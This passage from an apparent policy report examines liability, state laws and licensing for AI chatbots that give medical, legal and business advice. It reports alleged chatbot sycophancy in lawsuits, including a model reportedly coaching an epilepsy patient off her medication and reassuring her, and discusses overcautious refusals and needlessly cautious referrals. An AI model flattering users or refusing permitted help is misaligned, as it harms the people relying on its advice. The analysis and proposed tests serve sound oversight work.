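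| Product liability | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the harm | A court may decide that a chatbot, or what it tells people, is not a product |
| Negligent misstatement | The company carelessly told him something false, and he lost by reasonably relying on it | Disclaimers, and the fact that flattery is often opinion |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | The claim is mostly about how the company described its product |

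### A fare to a funeral

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

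The case was unusually easy because the question had one right answer, which the airline knew, and the loss was the difference between two fares. The chatbot told the café owner nothing false. It called his plan brave and did not mention the missing customers, so he would find it much harder to claim for misstatement.

A disclaimer can also defeat this kind of claim. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that people who give careless information can be liable to those who rely on it, even without a contract. But the bank escaped liability because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". British law now gives consumers some protection against unfair terms, and it prevents businesses from using disclaimers to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury.

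### Is a chatbot a product?

Claimants have a strong reason to want courts to treat chatbots as products, because American law generally does not let sellers disclaim liability for injuries that defective products cause. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on the first test.

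Courts have been reluctant to apply such rules to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had used an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to pick and eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot has something in common with both, since it conveys information but also applies it to one person's circumstances.

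*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first important test. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot playing a fictional character, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. According to Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025), the judge wrote that the company's lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did not directly address Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That defence looks weak for a chatbot because the company's own model generates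 the replies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework".

No appeals court will review the Florida ruling in that case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court then dismissed the lawsuit. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the defendants also settled four other cases. The companies avoided a trial, but other courts can still disagree with the judge.

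OpenAI is contesting liability in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It had earlier argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claimants amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

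If other courts separate design from ideas, as the judge in *Garcia* did, claims about sycophancy may be more likely to succeed than claims about simple mistakes. A tendency to agree with users appears across millions of conversations and comes from training, which is a design choice, whereas a wrong statement about a drug is more like the error in the mushroom book.

### An epilepsy patient's doubts

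The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death, filed on 27 October 2026, is closer to an ordinary malpractice claim. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, had lost her job and needed another by mid-February to stay in the United States. She feared that her seizure medicine was slowing her speech. Her parents allege that in January ChatGPT told her a lower dose was reasonable and then designed a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days. She died in February. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

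This complaint centers on a chatbot pleasing its user. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* reports that the chatbot first advised the woman to see a doctor, but within hours praised her for no longer relying on a doctor's prescription. When she wrote that she was a little scared, it replied, "You have absolutely no need to worry."

OpenAI could argue that its advice didn't cause Wan to stop the drug, because she wanted to stop and would have done so anyway. But her chat logs are a more complete record than most patients have of what their doctor told them, and in them she raised worries about the plan at least 158 times. This suggests that a firm warning might have changed her mind.

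The same kind of record can help the company. In *Raine*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy fostered his dependence on it and that it then encouraged him. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI replied that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The company denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

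**Terms of service.** OpenAI also argued that the boy had broken its terms, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. The second term is sensible advice, but people use ChatGPT mainly because they trust its answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK.

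IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* reports that Wan's neurologist said it would have been malpractice for him to tell her to stop a drug that was working. If a court held the chatbot to a doctor's standard, her parents could probably prove that its advice fell short. They accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. But courts judge a doctor by the customs of other doctors, and there is no comparable group of careful chatbots whose customs they could consult.

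As a substitute, the family's lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a rule against reproducing copyrighted text that users cannot override, but its guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. The difference is good evidence that a safer design was possible, but using the Model Spec against OpenAI also gives other developers a reason to publish less about their rules.

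### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in California, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) names the cases, and the claimants' supporting brief lists "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the alleged design faults. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two more cases, from October, in which users say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

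| Case | Main complaint | Is pleasing part of it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Wrong information about a fare | No | Customer won in 2024 |
| *Garcia* | A boy's attachment to a chatbot | Not the main point | Settled |
| *Raine* | Dependence and encouragement of suicide | Yes | Coordinated with other California cases |
| Soelberg estate | Support for delusions before a murder-suicide | Yes | Federal judge let it proceed in April |
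| Wan's parents | Support for stopping a medicine | Yes | Filed in October |
| Eight states | False claims of safety | Yes | Filed in October |

The April ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI wanted the federal case thrown out because the family had also sued in a state court.

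Some medical claims concern inaccurate advice, which even a candid chatbot could give. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

### The states step in

On 10 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states and territories announced a letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

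A letter from 40 state attorneys general treats sycophancy as a possible breach of existing law. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) says that the attorneys general called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. They defined such outputs as those of a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting the people who rate it. To prove in court that a model fits this definition, a state would need evidence about how the company trained it. Proving that the model changes its advice to suit the user would be easier.

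The letter created no new duty, but five of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 had signed it. Florida, another signatory, had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The harms the states cite range from encouragement of violence to poor tax advice. They also present sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent.

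States can avoid some obstacles that a bereaved family faces. To show that a company misled the public, they need not prove what a particular user would have done if the chatbot had given a better answer. They can also ask for changes to the product. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists court orders, penalties, damages and the recovery of profits among the states' demands. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the lawsuits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, so the threat is serious. But a company can stop making false safety claims by promising less, without changing how its chatbot behaves.

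### A model bill and a European directive

Legislators could settle whether chatbots are products, and *People-First Chatbot Bill* by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) offers American states a model text that does so. It makes anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot liable for any injury the chatbot causes a user, even if they took all reasonable care. It also bars companies from implying that a chatbot's output is equivalent to advice from a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. A New York bill goes further on professional advice. More than 70 organisations have endorsed the model text, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026).

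The liability clause is very broad. It does not require a defect, and the text does not define "injury". If a chatbot correctly suggests that a user ask his doctor about a common drug, and the user has a rare reaction to it, the company might have to pay. Yet the clause covers only injuries to users, so it would not help the victims of a gunman whom a chatbot had encouraged.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is narrower. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces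 excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so the café owner could not use it to recover his savings. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have eased fault-based claims over AI, so he would have to rely on national law.

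According to the preamble, information is also not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A user who sues over a chatbot's medical advice will have to persuade a court that the fault lay in the software, not in the information it gave. As in the United States, this might be easier for a pattern of flattery than for a single error.

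### Do AI advisers practise defensively?

Doctors respond to legal risk by ordering more tests. A chatbot cannot order a scan, so its developer would respond by making it refuse questions, add disclaimers and tell users to see a professional. None of these is necessarily defensive. For example, a competent friend would also have told Wan to see her neurologist.

The best-known count suggests that disclaimers have become rarer. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released between 2022 and 2025. Medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 models' answers to the questions, but in only about 1% of the 2025 models' answers. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%. Developers seem to have cared more about making their models sound useful than about protecting themselves from liability.

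The count of disclaimers ends in 2025, when most lawsuits over chatbot advice were only beginning, so it does not show how companies respond to being sued. It also leaves out refusals and the warnings in terms of service. Some of the missing disclaimers may have been useful, so the fall in their number does not mean that the advice improved.

Developers' published policies on advice differ in emphasis. In October 2025 OpenAI restated in its usage policies that people may not use its services for tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Its product answers hundreds of millions of health questions, so users will often break this rule, and it protects the company more than it guides them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude can give frank advice that fits the person's situation and is based on real care rather than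 defensive caution. It also says Claude should take account of legal harm to Anthropic. These are the company's aims, and only tests of the model could show whether Claude meets them.

The one clear sign of a company responding to legal pressure comes from Thubron, who reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the Raine family sued. Some of those conversations would have been dangerous and could have led to a lawsuit, but others, which carried no such legal risk, might have helped a teenager who had nobody else to talk to.

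### Which errors lead to lawsuits

| What the chatbot does | What the user or his family sees | Likely lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a plan to stop a vital medicine | A death, and a record of the conversation | Wrongful death |
| Sends a healthy user to a doctor | A wasted appointment, and relief | None |
| Refuses to discuss a symptom that turns out to be serious | A late diagnosis, with no bad answer to blame | Very difficult |
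| Tells a user he was right in a quarrel with his sister | A supportive answer | None |

Liability therefore gives a developer good reason to make its chatbot cautious about suicide and prescription drugs, but almost no reason to make it candid about quarrels or business plans. Suppose excessive agreement contributes to ten deaths a year, each costing the company $5 million in settlements, and also leads a million people to make decisions that cost them $500 each. The company pays $50 million for the deaths and nothing for the other losses, which total $500 million. A filter that detects dangerous conversations might save the company most of the $50 million while leaving the chatbot just as agreeable in other conversations.

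If this is right, chatbots will become more guarded on subjects that have led to lawsuits and keep flattering users on the rest. There is some evidence against this. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in Wan's case, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, which removed its flattery on every subject, though the company may also have had commercial reasons. Wan's parents sued more than eight months later. Because lawsuits can come after a model has been withdrawn, they deter companies mainly through the liability they expect for the next one.

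### Fault, strict liability and guidelines

Suppose a million users ask a chatbot whether a symptom is serious. Its answers lead 10,000 of them to get treatment sooner, which is worth $20,000 to each. It falsely reassures another 200, who lose $200,000 each. In total, users gain $200 million and lose $40 million. The company could prevent 50 of the 200 errors by spending $200,000 on better testing, but nobody yet knows how to prevent the other 150.

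**Strict liability** makes the company pay for every harmful error, whether or not it was careful. The company will do the testing, because that saves $10 million in damages. It will still owe $30 million for the remaining errors, or $30 a user, and it gets none of the $200 million. If it refuses to answer, it owes nothing, though 2% of the users might cancel subscriptions worth $240 a year, which costs only $4.8 million. The company will probably refuse, and its users will be much worse off.

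**Fault-based liability** makes the company pay only for errors that reasonable care would have prevented. The company does the testing, owes nothing more and keeps answering questions. This result is better, but a court must be able to tell the 50 errors from the 150. Until it is clear what courts will count as reasonable care, a company may still refuse to answer for fear of liability. An injured user must also pay experts to examine a model that the company understands far better than the user does. The European rules on disclosure and presumptions reduce that disadvantage without making the company pay for every error.

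**Guideline-based liability** protects a company that meets a published standard. The standard might require a chatbot to advise against stopping a seizure drug without consulting a doctor, and to keep doing so when the user objects. Doctors in Maine hardly used their safe harbour, but a standard for chatbots has the advantage that a regulator can check compliance with repeated test conversations. The company would know in advance what it had to do, but it could also train its model to pass the published conversations while still failing slightly different ones. The regulator would therefore have to keep some conversations secret and repeat the tests after each update.

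For known dangers such as this one, guidelines are the most promising of the three, with fault-based liability for harms that no guideline covers yet. Strict liability fits less well because it suits products whose sellers can charge for the good they do, and AI companies mostly can't charge for each sound answer. A guideline could also deal with mild flattery, which is unlikely to be dealt with in court, because a regulator can test for it before anyone is hurt.

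## Licensing advisers, human and artificial

A guideline protects the companies that follow it but leaves everyone else free to give advice, whereas a licensing law restricts in advance who may advise. Such a law does four things, and a government could adopt some without the others.

| What a licence does | In medicine | Could it restrain client-pleasing? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests competence at entry | Exams and supervised training | Only if the test includes patients who argue |
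| Bars the unlicensed | Practising without a licence is a crime | Perhaps, by leaving clients fewer places to get a yes |
| Imposes a code of conduct | Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors to prescribe only what serves the patient's needs | Yes, if anyone enforces it |
| Allows removal | A board can suspend or revoke the licence | Only if someone reports the adviser |

Economists mostly dislike banning unlicensed advisers, because it reduces supply and raises prices. But scarcity may make advisers less eager to please. In New York, garages inspecting cars passed more of them when they had more competitors nearby, and a doctor whose patients have nowhere else to go can refuse an antibiotic without losing them. That doctor can also keep patients waiting and charge them more. And licensed advisers can still compete with one another to be agreeable.

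### Better advice or dearer advice

Morris Kleiner, an economist at the University of Minnesota, and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that 29% of American workers needed a government licence, up from about 5% in the early 1950s, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar people without one. Kleiner's review *Reforming Occupational Licensing Policies* (2015) found much better evidence that licensing raises prices than that it raises quality. A White House report from the same year found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of the 11 studies it reviewed, but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

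*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examines a large online platform for home repairs. Customers choosing a plumber or painter responded more to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again.

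This is stronger evidence about prices than about quality, because customers judged the quality. They can see whether a tap drips, but not whether the wiring behind a wall is safe. If licensing led electricians to refuse dangerous requests, it might even lower their ratings.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by D. Mark Anderson and his co-authors, measured deaths instead. It found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% when American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Kleiner and three colleagues, studied a much later and narrower rule. It found that stricter limits on what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

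Both results make sense if licensing helps most where no standard existed before and does little for people who are already well trained. AI advisers resemble the midwives in that few have to pass any outside test before they start giving advice.

The content of a licensing exam can affect advisers' conduct as well as their knowledge. In 2010 an American exam for investment advisers cut its coverage of rules and ethics to make room for more technical material. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and year, and found that those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. Licensing has limits, though, since the Canadian advisers who bought overpriced funds for themselves were also licensed.

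### What boards punish

Licensing boards discipline few people. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted about 3 serious actions for every 1,000 American doctors in 2011. *Physicians Disciplined by a State Medical Board* (Morrison and Wickersham, 1998) examined the offences of 375 disciplined doctors in California. Negligence or incompetence accounted for 34% of the offences, misuse of alcohol or drugs for 14%, inappropriate prescribing for 11%, inappropriate contact with patients for 10% and fraud for 9%. The board revoked about a fifth of the licences.

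Inappropriate prescribing is the category most likely to include doctors who gave patients what they asked for, but it also covers doctors who sold prescriptions to addicts. A patient who leaves with the drug he wanted has no reason to complain to the board.

Financial advisers often stay in business even after clients report them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settlement with a customer or a penalty from a regulator. A third of these were repeat offenders, and advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

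Firms punished misconduct more harshly than the licensing system did. About 48% of advisers left their firm within a year of committing misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. Of every 100 offenders, about 52 kept their jobs and 21 found new ones, so roughly 73 were still advising. Firms that employed more offenders were also more willing to hire advisers with a record of misconduct. These records were available to clients on a free public website, but publishing them did not drive these advisers out of the industry.

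### New York's ban on unlicensed advice

A state can apply licensing to AI by barring AI systems from doing what only licensed people may do, or by licensing the systems themselves.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 takes the first approach. As introduced, the bill (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025) barred a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if it came from a person. The ban covered law, medicine and a dozen other professions, from nursing to architecture, but not financial advice. Users could sue for their losses even if they had been told they were talking to a machine, and could recover legal fees if the violation was wilful.

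The law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* pointed out that the word "substantive" would have caused trouble. Suppose a man with kidney disease asks about ibuprofen. A chatbot could reply that the drug reduces inflammation, that people with kidney disease should usually avoid it, or that he should stop taking it because of last week's blood test. The first reply is information and the third is surely medical advice. The second may be the one he most needs, but a court would have to decide whether it is information or advice.

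The bill also exempted developers that only license their technology to another company. It would have covered OpenAI, which runs its own chatbot. But a hospital that built a chatbot on another company's model would have been solely responsible for flattery that the developer's training caused.

The stated justification for a New York bill on chatbot liability cites a warning from psychologists about chatbots "programmed to reinforce, rather than challenge" a user's thinking (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). That warning is about client-pleasing, but the bill's text treated a chatbot that flatters a patient the same as one that challenges him, because both give advice. The right to sue would have reintroduced the distinction indirectly, since a user could recover damages only if the advice harmed him.

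The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that the law should treat a chatbot that claims to have a medical licence as it treats a person who makes the same claim. A committee of lawyers supported the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026). Lawyers stand to gain if chatbots cannot give legal advice, as critics pointed out. One told Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) that the ban was "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Another compared it to removing law books from libraries. Licensing has raised worries about protectionism before. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt North Carolina's dental board from antitrust law. The board, run mostly by dentists, had told non-dentists to stop whitening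 teeth.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* made a more precise objection. The bill's title referred to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but a company could be liable even if its chatbot had never claimed to hold a licence.

The New York State Senate rewrote the bill on 26 May 2026 in a way that meets this objection. Under the new text, an operator breaks the law only by knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a professional. The bill now replaces private lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, and it protects an operator when a user deliberately bypasses the safeguards. Disclaimers still don't protect operators from liability, and the exemption for developers remains. The New York State Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is stricter because it omits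 the word "knowingly" and the protection for operators whose safeguards are bypassed.

Neither version became law before lawmakers adjourned in early June. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows the Senate bill in the Rules Committee from 5 June. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless lawmakers return to it.

The amendment makes the bill easier to defend but much less useful against flattery. A chatbot that coaches a patient to stop taking a vital drug, without claiming to be a doctor, would probably not violate the amended bill.

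### What other laws forbid

| Law or bill | What it bars | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, original | Substantive advice reserved for licensed professions | Users, by suing |
| New York S7263, amended | Posing as a licensed professional | Attorney general |
| Illinois, since August 2025 | Therapy by an AI system | The state's professional regulator |
| California, since January 2026 | Implying that care or advice comes from a licensed health professional | Licensing boards |
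| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Flattery, among other things, in chats with minors | Attorney general |

Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and other support, but a company that offers AI therapy to the public can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) lists similar restrictions in Nevada and Tennessee, and notes that a Virginia bill as broad as New York's original bill never got out of committee. Banning AI therapy prevents flattery in those sessions, but the ban doesn't cover a lonely person who tells a general chatbot about his marriage unless the state treats every such conversation as therapy.

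California's law is narrower in what it forbids but applies to developers as well as deployers. It removes false credentials as one reason for misplaced trust. Most ChatGPT users already know that it isn't a doctor, so the law will change little for them. Federal consumer law also covers some false claims. Dechert notes that in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission obtained an order restricting what the company DoNotPay could claim about its AI legal service.

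New York's S9051B, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, is the only law in the table that addresses pleasing directly. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists flattering a minor or acting sycophantically among the features the law prohibits. The chatbot also may not suggest that it has a professional relationship with the user. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), and families can't sue under the law.

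The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that the law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. A teacher who praises a good essay isn't flattering the pupil, and a chatbot needs to be able to praise good work too. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law also forbids a chatbot to present opinions as its own, which might make it less likely to tell a 16-year-old plainly that his plan is bad. But the law regulates conduct without requiring an exam or a licence, so a state can forbid flattery without first licensing AI advisers.

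### Prescription renewals in Utah

Proposals to license AI systems have come mainly from medicine. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that clinical AI could be licensed in a somewhat similar way to clinicians. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it.

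Utah has gone furthest in practice. In January 2026 it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a clinician's existing prescription for up to 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026), state and federal law would normally forbid this arrangement, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

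Utah's permission is a waiver rather than a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that accepting a company into its programme does not endorse or approve the product. But the pilot resembles a doctor's training, because supervision decreases as the system demonstrates competence. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients, then 10% of cases, and later a random sample.

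Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommendations. When the system referred a patient to a clinician instead of renewing, doctors considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious.

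The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so his opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence yet that patients had benefited.

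The doctors' verdicts imply that, out of 100 requests, the system would renew about two that neither doctor supported and refer up to nine needlessly. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more may well be right, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills can come to harm. But patients want approvals, the company gains when they come back, and the feedback also favours approval. Each adjustment could be reasonable while the system gradually becomes too lenient. A regulator should therefore ask for the rate of wrong approvals after every adjustment.

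The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the pilot was a controlled test. The American College of Physicians objected that a refill request can be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that a patient who only wants pills may not mention it.

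In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, lets AI write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% monthly. This time the licensing board met the company beforehand and chose a doctor to oversee the reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* adds that the state is setting up a network of outside evaluators.

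Spot checks of this size will catch a disaster but could easily miss a gradual change. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 2% of them wrong, and a doctor checks 100. The doctor can expect to find two errors, or four if an update doubles the error rate. But even at the old rate, the doctor would find four or more by chance in about one month in seven.

### An exam with patients who argue

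An AI adviser's knowledge is easier to test than the soundness of its advice. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, and newer models have more knowledge. A test of whether an AI gives sound advice has to include someone who doesn't want to hear that advice.

In PLAB 2, a British exam for doctors trained abroad, actors play patients, and an examiner can see how a candidate handles one who is upset or demanding. The United States dropped its own national exam with actors in 2021. A similar exam for an AI adviser can use a second AI model to play the patient at little cost, although people should check a sample of the conversations.

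In the central exercise, the adviser would give a correct answer and the user would then object without offering any new reason. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on three leading models, using mathematical and medical questions. When challenged, the models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. The models are now out of date, but the distinction between these two kinds of change is still useful, because an adviser should change its answer when it was wrong.

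An exam that counted only how often a model stood firm would reward stubbornness, so half of the objections should contain a fact that ought to change the advice, such as an allergy the patient had forgotten to mention. Suppose one model withstands 95% of the empty objections but changes its advice after only 40% of the good ones, while another withstands 85% of the empty ones and changes its advice after 90% of the good ones. The second is clearly the better adviser, although the first would score higher on firmness alone.

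The conversations also have to be long. A model that keeps to a correct answer 95% of the time when a user objects has only a 60% chance of withstanding ten objections, assuming each is independent of the last. A single follow-up question would not have revealed the change of advice alleged in the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death.

Finally, the exam should include cases like the café plan, in which the user never asks the important question. An examiner could give the adviser some plans with a fatal flaw and some without, and mark it down for failing to mention a real flaw or for inventing one in a sound plan.

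### Which version holds the licence

An AI adviser may change much more in the month after it is licensed than a doctor does. If GPT-4o had been licensed just before its sycophantic update, most users would soon have been using a different model from the one that was assessed.

A deployer can also change the advice without changing the model. If a hospital tells its chatbot to keep patients happy, the chatbot may start giving in to objections it used to withstand. The licence should therefore apply to the product people use, including its instructions and its memory of earlier conversations. The deployer would hold the licence, and the developer would have to say when the underlying model changed.

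A regulator could retest a model more thoroughly than any medical board could examine a doctor. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the model's rate of holding to correct answers had fallen from 95% to 90%, the regulator would need about 435 test conversations with each version, which software could run in an afternoon. Checking the marking and writing new cases that the developer hasn't seen would take longer.

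Companies update their products often, and a full exam each time could delay urgent fixes. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers describe in advance which changes they plan to make and how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. A licensing body could do the same for AI advisers, but require a full exam whenever a developer changes how it uses ratings from users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

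Removing a licence would be harder. A company that lost one could retrain the model slightly and apply again under a new name, much as a dismissed financial adviser finds another firm, so the record should follow the company. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a system that millions of people use every day, because this would affect far more people than suspending one doctor. Restricting the system would be easier. The regulator could, for instance, bar it from advising anyone to stop taking a prescribed drug until it passes that part of the exam again.

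## Testing whether a corrective has worked on an AI adviser

Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop its business chatbot from flattering people, and a year later the company reports that complaints have halved. People rarely complain about praise, so the drop is weak evidence that the chatbot would now warn the man with the café plan. To find out, an auditor has to give the chatbot plans like his before and after the change and compare the advice.

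### A paired test

The test is an audit study with a chatbot in place of the human adviser.

1. Choose cases with a defensible right answer. The café plan qualifies because arithmetic shows that it will fail. About half the plans should be sound.
2. Write each case twice with the same facts. In one version the user hopes to go ahead, and in the other he would rather drop the plan.
3. Write both versions with and without a commercial interest, such as an instruction that a lender pays for every customer who borrows to open a business.
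4. Put all four versions to the chatbot before the corrective and again afterwards, each time in a new conversation.
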